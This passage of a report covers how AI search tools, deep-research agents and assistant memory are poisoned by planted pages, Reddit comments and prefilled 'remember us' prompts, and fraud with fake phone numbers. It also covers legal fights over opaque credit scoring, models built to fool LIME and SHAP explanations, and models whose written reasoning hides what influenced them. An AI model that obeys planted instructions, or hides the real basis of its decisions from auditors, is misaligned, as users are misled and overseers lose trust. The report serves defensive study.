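After publishing a page, an attacker therefore still needs at least to get it into a search engine's index, though Google indexed the pages on the first two kinds of site within 48 hours. The whole study cost $1,080.

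Guerra and colleagues found no overall difference between the three assistants and conclude that users cannot protect themselves by switching. In their table, however, Gemini repeated or listed pages from the established site twice as often as ChatGPT did, but was much less likely to use pages from new sites. The team's statistical model gave each assistant a single overall effect, so these opposite tendencies largely cancelled out. A user can't benefit from this difference without knowing where the attacker has published, but a developer might learn from it.

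Pages tied to a recent news event did best, and pages supporting a conspiracy theory did worst. Assistants may prefer recent pages and treat loaded questions with more caution, but the team did not test this. It also designed 46 pages to include features that marketers recommend for attracting AI systems, such as statistics and an early summary. These pages did no better than the ten without these features, but ten pages are too few to rule out a modest effect.

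The 31 per cent overstates how often a user would be misled, because it includes answers with a warning, for instance that nobody else had confirmed the claim. Of the 149 answers that used or cited a planted page's content, 40 had a warning. The other 109, or 22 per cent of all answers, passed on the false content without a warning. The success rate was only slightly lower for sceptical questions than for neutral ones, at 28 against 31 per cent, but sceptical questions raised the share of answers with a warning from 16 to 41 per cent.

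The experiment skips the hardest part of a real attack, which is getting people to ask about the invented term. Parents who ask which supplements are safe will not find a page about Ulvexa. But each topic had only one planted page, and a real attacker could publish several that appear to confirm one another.

### Thirteen words in a comment

An attacker can also add false content to a page that assistants already use. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied this at Cornell Tech with deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a report with sources. They gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 subjects, such as antivirus software and cancelling an internet contract. Pages that ordinary users can write on, mostly Reddit threads, made up 17 to 23 per cent of what the agents retrieved. The agents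 kept retrieving the same pages however the user phrased the question. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions about comparing products.

The researchers simulated this by intercepting search results on their way to the agent and adding a sentence of about 13 words to the extract from one page. They posted nothing on Reddit. In one example, the sentence recommended Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant near Austin that does not exist. In its report, the agent called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread.

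The chance that a report mentions the invented product is the chance that the agent retrieves the altered page, multiplied by the chance that it then repeats the claim. For the agent Co-STORM this was

0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307, or 31 per cent.

Across the three agents, the figure was 22 to 37 per cent. The paper's higher figure of 38 to 51 per cent covers only cases where the search had returned the altered page.

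Even the lower figures may overstate the effect of a real comment. The planted sentence always appeared in the search extract, which was only about 25 words long before the addition, but a Reddit commenter cannot choose which words a search engine shows. A second test avoided this problem by adding about 130 words to the end of three full threads for each subject. The planted text made up less than 4 per cent of what the agents retrieved, yet 18 to 31 per cent of the reports still mentioned the invented product.

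The attack's success varied widely by subject. Once an agent had retrieved the altered page, it recommended an invented roadside-assistance service in 45 to 100 per cent of its reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30 per cent. The attack failed for weight-loss supplements because the agents did not retrieve the targeted pages. In a later test with 460 questions adapted from supplement forums, however, 10 per cent of reports recommended a compound that does not exist. Zhang and colleagues ran that test after moderators of such forums said that people were already trying this kind of manipulation.

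All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to fool. The researchers did not attack commercial products because they considered it unethical to plant falsehoods on the real web. Instead, they counted the sources those products cite. User-written pages made up 12.1 per cent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4 per cent (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI's equivalent.

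### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

Some businesses have tried to influence assistants through stored memory. In February 2026 Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* described buttons on company websites that offer to summarise a page. Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt combines a request for the summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant complies, the instruction stays in its memory as though the user had chosen it.

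Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found more than 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. Every company was a real business, and one sold security products. Some requests inserted whole passages of advertising copy. The companies did not need much skill, because free tools generate the buttons. The makers of these tools advertise them as a way for websites to "build presence in AI memory".

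Microsoft calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning", although it does not change the model's training. Its researchers counted attempts by looking for suspicious links in email traffic. They did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the instruction or whether any recommendation changed. The count could be far too low, since it covers only links that passed through email. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time. Its most alarming example, a finance director who commits millions to a supplier on a manipulated assistant's advice, is hypothetical.

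### False customer-service numbers

The best evidence that planted content reaches ordinary users comes from fraud. In December 2025 the security company Aurascape (2025) described what it believed was the first real-world campaign to make AI search tools recommend false phone numbers for airlines. The fraudsters had planted the numbers on hacked government and university sites, on blogs, in YouTube descriptions and in Yelp reviews. According to Gizmodo, the numbers appeared in answers from Perplexity and in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* documents a separate case in which an AI summary gave Apple Pay users a false support number, which fraudsters used to ask for sensitive account information.

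The practice had grown by September 2026. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports on a campaign called Dark Sourcery, uncovered by three Israeli security researchers. Their detection system found active attacks on customers of 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. Thousands of new posts with false phone numbers appeared every day. The fraudsters put emojis and unusual characters into the numbers to get past filters, but AI systems could still read them. Someone who wanted to cancel a flight, for example, could reach a professional-sounding call centre that offered to do it for much more than the airline's fee.

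The campaign targeted 374 brands, but that count does not show how many assistants gave out a false number, how often they did so or how many people paid. The researchers documented scams in progress, not just attempts, but nobody has measured the damage.

In April 2026, Virgin Media O2, a British telecoms company, warned customers about false support numbers in AI search results (ISPreview, 2026). In June, TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reported that the scam-checking service Ask Silver had found fake online shops in AI-generated answers.

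Fraudsters planted false customer service numbers in ordinary search results for years before chatbots, so some of these victims would have lost money anyway. AI may make the fraud easier, because a single number in a confident answer gives callers less reason for suspicion than a list of unfamiliar websites. Customer service may also be a partial data void, because many companies make their phone numbers hard to find and fraudulent numbers can fill the gap.

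### What firms have done about it

Microsoft says it filters known manipulative prompts, separates a user's instructions from outside content, and lets users see and delete what its Copilot assistant remembers. In several cases, it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. This suggests the filters stop at least some attacks, but Microsoft was judging its own product and did not publish a success rate.

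Reddit says it has fought spam and coordinated manipulation for two decades. According to Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams*, Reddit recently began asking suspicious automated accounts for verification. That should make mass posting harder, but it would not stop a person from posting a 13-word comment by hand. A forum about medical supplements also changed its moderation rules after it noticed planted posts. Zhang and colleagues did not test how long such posts survive moderation, which is probably one of the main factors in whether the attack works in practice.

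Google and OpenAI gave the Dark Sourcery researchers little help, according to Globes. Google replied that its programme of rewards for reporting security flaws does not cover misleading AI answers, though this does not rule out action by another department. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because its model's answers vary from one query to the next. Even if only one answer in 50 contains a false number, about 200 of every 10,000 people who ask will get it. Several of the affected brands also declined to act, saying that nobody had broken into their systems. Removing posts one at a time achieves little, because AI search tools can still find archived copies.

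Zhang and colleagues tested several technical defences and concluded that none stopped the attack without making reports worse. Their results are less discouraging for the simplest defence, ignoring websites where anyone can post, which cut one agent's average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers argue that the score hardly reflects the loss of first-hand accounts, which is a fair point for questions about restaurants but less so for questions about medicines. This defence would also miss false numbers on hacked university sites.

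Looking for unnatural text failed completely, because the planted sentences read more smoothly than real comments. Comparing reports with and without the planted text did not help either, because the attack changed so little of each report. A second model could check every extract from a user-written page before the agent reads it. This would increase the agent's model calls by 7 to 11 per cent, but the paper does not report how many planted sentences such a check would catch.

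Alyukov and colleagues prefer to address the voids themselves. Search engines already show warnings for some queries with few reliable results, though inconsistently, and they could pass these warnings on to assistants. They could also work with news organisations to cover neglected subjects before someone plants false content about them. Airlines and banks could take a similar approach to customer-service fraud by publishing their phone numbers where customers and search engines can easily find them.

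## Opacity and why errors stay hidden

People turned down by a lender's model can rarely check the decision, whereas anyone can open a planted web page and check its claims. The lender holds the application, and another company may hold the formula. A secret formula can be accurate, but opacity lets any errors affect more people before anyone finds them, and it leaves those people with little evidence when they complain.

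### Where opacity comes from

A system can be opaque because its vendor treats the method as a trade secret, because the model is too complex for anyone to understand, or because the deployer never recorded what it did or asked how the product works. These causes need different remedies. A court can order a company to reveal a secret, for example, but not to produce records that never existed.

Missing records mainly stop people from noticing errors. Barcelona's employment agency could not see its vendor's matching logic. It also kept no record of the keywords its own staff searched for, their reasons for passing over a candidate or, as Galdón-Clavell found, the people a search left out. If someone searched for "recent graduate" and the program dropped most people over 45, the agency's files would show only the profiles that came back. Publishing the vendor's entire program would not reveal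 the problem, because the fault would lie in the search terms.

Secrecy mainly obstructs people who already suspect a mistake and want to contest it. In 2020 the city of Gothenburg assigned children to schools with a program that measured distance in a straight line, even across the river, so some children faced long journeys. Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher and one of the parents, sued the city. She lost because the court expected her to prove how the program had gone wrong, and she did not have the code. Swedish law gives everyone a general right to see official documents. Vinge and Fjaestad (2025), who discuss the case in *Algorithmic Rule*, argue that this right loses its force when officials put the rules into code and then cannot explain a decision.

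Complexity causes the most trouble when someone tries to fix a fault. Investigators at St George's could read how many points the admissions program deducted for a foreign name. A language model, by contrast, has billions of weights, and none of them represents only foreign names. Its developer can retrain and retest it, but cannot delete the bias and be sure it is gone.

Even a developer with full access cannot fully explain how its language model arrives at an answer. A rejected job applicant would therefore learn very little from the model's weights, even if a court ordered the developer to hand them over.

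Outsiders can sometimes find an error without seeing a system's formula. ProPublica measured COMPAS's error rates using only scores and court records. Data on what happened to people is often more useful than the program's code for noticing unequal treatment.

### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores among the reasons for refusing probation and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

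Loomis appealed, partly because COMPAS's vendor, Northpointe, keeps its weights secret and he could not check whether the scores were accurate. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The judges pointed out that he had received a list of 21 questions and answers, including his 12 earlier arrests, and could have corrected any mistakes. He could also have argued that other facts showed the scores were wrong. But a defendant who checks the answers for a miscounted arrest still cannot tell whether COMPAS gives arrests too much weight.

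Loomis and the state could not agree on how COMPAS used a defendant's sex. Loomis argued that it counted being a man as a risk factor. The state argued that it assessed everyone in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The first method would have counted against Loomis, but the second would have helped him if men generally score higher, because a man would then rank lower among men than a woman with the same answers would rank among women. The court held that using sex made the scores more accurate, but it did not settle which account was right.

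The ruling restricts judges but requires nothing of Northpointe. Wisconsin judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a COMPAS score must carry written cautions, such as that the weights are secret, that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minorities, and that nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin. These cautions are of limited use, because a judge who reads them learns that a score may be wrong but not by how much or in which direction.

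In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and that few answers were available. Her colleagues had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief, though she wrote that "the court needed all the help it could get."

The Kansas Court of Appeals went slightly further the next year in *State v Walls* (2017). John Walls had asked to see the risk assessment that put him under stricter supervision, but had received only the cover page. The court cancelled his sentence and ordered the trial court to show him the questions, his answers and the score for each answer. Unlike Loomis's list, these scores reveal something about how the assessment works. However, the order excluded the vendor's proprietary material, which Walls had not requested, and the court did not designate the opinion for publication, which limits its value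 as a precedent.

### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet

European courts have demanded more of companies under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The law restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. It also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In July 2018 a woman whom the court papers call OQ applied for a €5,000 loan from the German lender TeamBank. The credit agency SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96 per cent, and the bank turned her down. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the bank read the score as "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no missed payments on file for her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to reveal which facts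 it had used and how it weighted them. It added that customers such as the bank made the actual decisions.

SCHUFA could explain the loan applicant's credit score but said it had decided nothing. The bank had made the decision but generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so the applicant had nobody to ask for a full explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. An agency whose scores are used this way needs a legal basis for its scoring and must explain the logic. The person scored can contest the result and ask for human intervention.

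The CJEU did not say how detailed the explanation had to be until February 2025, in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian operator had refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A Vienna court thought the customer should get the mathematical formula, the values the company had assigned to him, and a list of other people's scores covering a year, according to cdbf.ch's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*.

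The CJEU took a different approach, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. National law cannot impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

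### How later courts applied the rulings

OQ's case then returned to Wiesbaden, where the administrative court ruled in her favour in November 2025. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA must tell her which data it used, rank them by their influence on her score, and explain how different data would have changed the score. It must also explain why 85.96 per cent counted as high risk. It may keep its formula and statistical comparison groups secret. SCHUFA had argued that it would lose a competitive advantage through disclosure, but by then it had announced a new score with public rules, so the judges saw no good reason to withhold the explanation.

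The ruling came more than seven years after the bank refused the loan. It only required the regional data protection authority to act against SCHUFA. The authority could choose which measures to take, as a summary by IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, notes. SCHUFA could also appeal.

German courts have disagreed about whether agencies may keep their scoring secret. In *Endurteil v. 04.04.2025* (2025), the LG München II, a regional court in Munich, held that an agency need not explain its scoring if there was no automated decision, and that it could in any case keep its algorithm secret. The LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025) required an agency to explain which data had affected a score and with what weight, and rejected trade secrecy as a defence. It also accepted that a feeling of powerlessness can justify damages. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto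 SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that a court in Bremen awarded €1,000 to a man whose score had prevented him from renting a home or getting insurance.

The requirement that a score must have led to a decision can be a serious obstacle to getting an explanation. In Austria, a mail-order company looked up a man's score in April 2019, and two years later he asked the credit agency for an explanation. A lower court supported him because a bad score could lead the company to refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), set that ruling aside in June 2026 because the possibility of such a decision was not enough, and the lower court had not established that one was made about him.

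A customer may never learn that a score caused a refusal, because the shop can offer fewer ways to pay. The German consumer federation vzbv has proposed requiring companies to tell people when a score led to a refusal or worse terms, and which agency calculated it. It also wants the law to presume that scores are decisive wherever companies use them. These proposals would fix the problem in the Austrian case, although the presumption would be wrong for companies that barely look at the score.

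SCHUFA has meanwhile replaced its secret scoring with a published points system for some of its customers. According to PPC Land, the new score uses 12 criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors, and people can calculate it themselves. SCHUFA advertises it as the world's first completely transparent credit score. But SCHUFA reports in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that only about 25 per cent of the firms that bought its older industry scores use the new one, and it expects about 50 per cent to do so by the end of 2026. People can therefore look up their new score and still lose a contract because of an older one.

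Publishing the points has not satisfied everyone either. A report by vzbv (2026) describes people whose rating fell from excellent to "good" or worse under the new score, although their finances and payment behaviour had not changed. One person in Bavaria called the drop neither transparent nor justified. These complaints do not show how common such drops are, and the new scale may simply label the same risk differently. Still, a customer can add up the points without learning why a criterion is worth so many, and checking whether the points are right requires data on who repaid their debts.

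### What developers disclose about training data

Language model developers disclose much less about their data than European courts now expect of a credit agency. The best-known measure of this disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. For the 2025 edition, published that December, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies, giving one point for each of 100 items a company disclosed about how it builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it.

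The average score was 41, or 36 without IBM, which got 95. Anthropic got 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about. The average had been 58 in 2024, but the team had since changed the questions and the selection of companies, so the fall does not prove that developers became more secretive.

A developer can publish a model's weights without being transparent about its data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba had released models that anyone could download, yet they scored 32, 31 and 26 on the index. The index measures disclosure rather than quality, so a company could earn points by carefully documenting a badly skewed dataset. Without such documentation, researchers have to study the data indirectly, as Waight and colleagues did when they looked for traces of Chinese state media in commercial models.

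### Explaining a refused loan

Suppose a lender calculates a score with the formula

500 + 4 × income in thousands of euros − 30 × missed payments + 5 × years at current address,

and lends to anyone with at least 620 points. Anna scores 570. An attribution method divides the gap between her score and a reference score among the facts in her application. Here the reference is the average applicant.

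| | Average applicant | Anna | Effect on Anna's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | €35,000 | €30,000 | −20 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 2 | −30 |
| Years at current address | 6 | 2 | −20 |
| Score | 640 | 570 | −70 |

By this account, Anna's missed payments lower her score the most, but the ranking depends on the reference. Suppose the average successful applicant earns €45,000, has 0.5 missed payments and has lived at the same address for seven years. Compared with them, Anna loses 60 points for income, 45 for missed payments and 25 for her address. Income now ranks first, although neither Anna nor the formula has changed. A company that has to rank factors by influence, as SCHUFA does, can therefore honestly give different answers.

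A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. With no missed payments, Anna would have scored 630 and got the loan. An income of €42,500 would also have been enough. Knowing about the missed payments matters most to her if the lender recorded them by mistake, because she can then contest the refusal. The CJEU's suggestion about different data implies this kind of explanation, and cdbf.ch considers such explanations a good method. But several counterfactuals are usually true at once, and the company chooses which to mention.

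Explanations are harder when facts interact. Suppose another model deducts 60 points only from people who have both a missed payment and a recent move. A popular method called SHAP adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes in the score. If the missed payment is added first, the score doesn't change until the move is added, when it drops by 60 points. In the other order, the score drops when the missed payment is added. SHAP therefore assigns 30 points to each fact. This is a reasonable way to divide the deduction, but it understates the effect of correcting an error, since removing either fact would restore all 60 points.

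### Explanations that hide the real reason

A dishonest vendor could design a model to produce misleading explanations. LIME, another common explanation method, makes many altered copies of an application, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. Some of the copies look unlike any real application. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that could distinguish such copies from real applications. These models discriminated by race or sex when assessing real people but applied a harmless rule to the copies, so the explanations could point to harmless factors. The trick also worked against SHAP, though less well.

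The experiments used datasets including COMPAS records and a German credit dataset. They do not show that any vendor has done this. An auditor who could read the code might notice the part that detects artificial copies, but a customer who receives only the explanation could not.

An accurate explanation can also leave discrimination hidden. Anna lost 20 points because she had moved recently. If immigrants move more often than other people but repay just as reliably, a recent move is a proxy for being an immigrant and unfairly lowers their scores, but her explanation would not show this. Finding it takes repayment records for many people, broken down by group. The individual rights that OQ won help people correct a wrong entry or an odd classification, but are much less useful for finding unequal treatment.

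Language models can explain their answers in readable prose, but those explanations may not be true. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

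The same problem occurs in hiring. Karvonen and Marks found that realistic prompts made models favour some candidates by race and sex, but the models' written reasoning gave no sign of this. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such hidden influences automatically, by changing one detail at a time in job, loan and university applications. It found that details such as fluency in Spanish or the formality of the writing affected models' decisions, though the models did not cite them as reasons.

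Developers have replaced the models in the 2025 studies, and newer ones may describe their reasoning more faithfully. But if a model's stated reasons don't mention race, that is still only weak evidence that race didn't affect its decision. An employer can test this better by changing the name on the application and running it again, although this also misses other proxies for race.

### The EU AI Act

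The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, tries to prevent opacity before anyone has to sue. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including most of those used for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets welfare benefits. Developers must train these systems on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also check the data for biases that could lead to discrimination.

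The documentation rules deal with missing records. A developer must describe how it built and tested the system, design the system to keep logs automatically, and give deployers instructions that cover its accuracy and known risks. Deployers must generally keep the logs for at least six months. In a case like Barcelona's, logs might preserve the search terms, if the rules covered the program at all, but they would not show a staff member's reasons for leaving someone off a shortlist.

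Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, it does not require the decision to be fully automated, so a company cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the result. However, the deployer must provide the explanation, and the SCHUFA case showed that a lender often does not know how a score was produced. The deployer's explanation can be only as good as the information it gets from the vendor. According to cdbf.ch, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling could help courts decide how much an Article 86 explanation must contain.

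The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, as Galdón-Clavell reports. The European Commission had reasonably argued that companies could not comply properly before the technical standards were ready, but the delay leaves people relying on the GDPR for another 16 months. Even then, the rules will largely not apply to systems already on the market until their makers significantly change the design, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply.

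Rules that began to apply in August 2025 require developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training data, including the web domains that supplied the most text. The summary would help someone find out whether a model learned from a particular newspaper, but it would reveal little about propaganda that other sites have copied.

### Arguments for secrecy

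A credit agency that has spent decades improving its statistics can fairly object to giving them to competitors. Under the Wiesbaden compromise, SCHUFA must explain its scores but may keep its formula secret, yet the explanations can reveal the formula. Anna's table shows that earning €5,000 less than average lowered her score by 20 points, so the lender gives four points per €1,000. A competitor could reconstruct the whole formula from that one explanation. A complex model would take many more, but companies are right that explanations leak information.

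Courts can limit the harm from secrecy by examining companies' secrets in private, as the CJEU requires when a company objects to disclosure. American courts can also order disclosure to the defence. In *United States v. Ellis*, a court made Cybergenetics show its DNA-analysis code to the defendant's lawyers. A court gains nothing from a secret formula if a simple public one predicts equally well. Justice Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests did as well as COMPAS. Simple models perform much worse at tasks such as reading scans or writing text, so that solution is not available there.

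The risk of gaming is a stronger argument for secrecy in some cases than in others. If Anna learns that missed payments lower her score and starts paying on time, the lender benefits too. But a benefit cheat who knows which transactions trigger an investigation can avoid them. An agency could keep such triggers secret and still disclose the personal characteristics it uses. Many of the inputs to Rotterdam's fraud model, such as age, sex and language skills, are hard to change, so disclosing them carries little risk. Disclosing them also has the greatest benefit, because they are among the inputs most likely to cause discrimination.

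Privacy is the best reason not to publish training data, which may include medical files or people's debts. The Vienna court's list of other people's scores raised the same concern. But auditors can study records without publishing them. Pymetrics gave researchers millions of applications, and the researchers published only totals. Privacy can also make discrimination harder to find. Nobody can compare groups if the records do not show who belongs to them, and most of the pymetrics applicants had not stated their race. The AI Act allows developers to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards, but they still have to persuade people to provide it.

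## Economic harm from wrong decisions and AI-assisted fraud

It is also hard to calculate what unequal decisions cost when records do not show who belongs to which group. AI can cause financial losses for people whom a system wrongly refuses or overcharges, organisations that rely on a faulty system, and victims of criminals who use AI. Lawyers and researchers have documented questionable credit and tenant scores but have rarely measured what anyone lost. Police can total fraud losses to the dollar but do not know how much AI contributed to them.

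### How credit scores disadvantage a group

A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay, mostly from how they have handled debt before. People who have borrowed little have short credit files, so lenders know less about them.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with an estimated 90 per cent chance of repaying. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, half with a 95 per cent chance of repaying and half with a 75 per cent chance. Everyone in group A has a credit file long enough to show which half they belong to, so the lender approves 500 of them. In group B, only 500 people have such a file, and the lender approves 250 of those. It scores the other 500 at the average, 85 per cent, and refuses them all, including 250 with a 95 per cent chance of repaying. Group B gets half as many loans as group A, even though the scores are correct on average for both groups.

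In *How Costly Is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that American credit scores were less accurate for groups that lenders have historically underserved, mainly because of the data in their files rather than how the scoring model used it. They estimated that making the scores equally precise would remove about half the gap in mortgage approvals. Additional data, such as records of rent payments, would therefore help much more than a better model.

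### SafeRent and Earnest

In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, lost an apartment because a "third-party service" had turned her down (Fortune, 2024). The service used a score from SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company, and Louis became the lead plaintiff in a class action. According to Cohen Milstein, one of the law firms that represented her, landlords could not adjust the score, and it ignored housing vouchers. Public authorities pay on average more than 73 per cent of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. On a rent of $1,500 a month, the tenant pays about $405, so a tenant's old debts are a poor guide to the landlord's risk.

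The plaintiffs alleged that the scores were disproportionately low for Black and Hispanic voucher holders. In July 2023 the court allowed most of the case to proceed, according to *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al* (2022), a case page from the National Consumer Law Center, which also represented the plaintiffs.

On 20 November 2024, a judge approved a $2.275 million settlement for voucher holders who lost housing in Massachusetts because of their SafeRent score, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024). SafeRent admitted no fault and maintained that its scores were lawful, and no court decided whether they discriminated. For five years, SafeRent must limit its use of scores and accept-or-decline advice, and landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's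 *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). The payment does not measure what the applicants lost, for instance in higher rent elsewhere or weeks without a home.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a July 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest, describes a scorecard for refinancing student loans. Earnest's staff had chosen its inputs and weights. Until September 2017, one input was the share of former students at the applicant's college who had defaulted on their loans. Two applicants with the same income and debts could therefore get different scores because of other students' defaults. The state alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused anyone without at least a green card, before considering whether they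 could repay.

Until 2018, Earnest's loan officers could overrule the scorecard, and in internal messages they discussed their own biases. The state alleged that Earnest then designed a model for new student loans at least partly to copy the earlier refinancing decisions, much as the St George's program had copied its selectors' decisions. It also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact.

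Some applicants could not have found out why Earnest refused them. US law requires a lender to give specific reasons for a refusal, but Earnest's staff had to pick them from a menu that lacked some of the real ones, including facts about the applicant's education, and they picked another reason when the right one was missing.

Earnest paid the state $2.5 million and denied all the allegations. It agreed to test its lending models every year and to keep records of their decisions for four years. The attorney general may use the money to compensate borrowers but does not have to. The settlement includes no estimate of how many people lost a loan or paid too much.

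### Algorithms compared with loan officers

Earnest's staff may have treated people as unequally as its models did, so it is useful to compare lending decisions made by staff with those made by models. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison for mortgages. It covers loans that the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee. The companies bear the risk of default and price it mainly by credit score and by the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers match on both, a difference in their interest rates should have little to do with risk.

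Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher rates than comparable borrowers. The estimated extra cost across these and other government-insured mortgages is more than $450 million a year. This is one of the few dollar estimates of lending discrimination, but it covers lenders of every type and cannot be attributed to AI. Online lenders that rely heavily on algorithms had similar gaps on the guaranteed loans and smaller gaps on some of the government-insured loans.

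Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) found a clearer benefit in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, a study of the Paycheck Protection Program, under which the US government guaranteed loans to small firms during the pandemic. Black-owned firms got these loans mostly from automated lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their procedures, the same banks lent more to Black-owned firms, which is good evidence that automation helped. But the lenders faced no credit risk, so they did not need to predict who would repay, the step where skewed records cause the most harm.

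In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues studied loan decisions at a high-cost British lender. They found that, judged by long-run profit, loan officers were biased against immigrants and older people. The lender assessed its staff on short-run results, so they had little reason to value customers who would be profitable later. The researchers estimated that using a model trained to predict long-run profit would have earned the lender more and eliminated the bias.

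*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared machine learning with an older statistical method on US mortgage data, with less encouraging results. Machine learning predicted defaults better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit, and gaps in interest rates grew in a simulated market. This is consistent with the other studies, because a gap that narrows when a formula replaces a prejudiced loan officer can widen again when a more flexible formula is adopted.

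Language models may reintroduce some of the prejudices of human loan officers. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) gave models real mortgage applications with the stated race changed. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical White applicants. Telling the models to be unbiased removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. This evidence is experimental, and a lender would not normally tell a model the applicant's race.

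### The US rule on unintentional discrimination in credit

Massachusetts relied partly on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. Such a case would be harder to bring today. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its regulation under the act. The regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, now says that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The change took effect on 21 July, according to NCLC.

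Intentional discrimination is still illegal. The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intent (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). A model trained on skewed records will rarely provide such evidence. The Federal Trade Commission ended its disparate-impact enforcement in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

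The rule may not last, because the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn it on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Housing cases like Louis's can also be brought under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that this act covers disparate impact, and an agency cannot overrule the court.

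States can use their own laws. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and housing (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards decisions based on race (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

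### Estimating the cost of wrongful refusals

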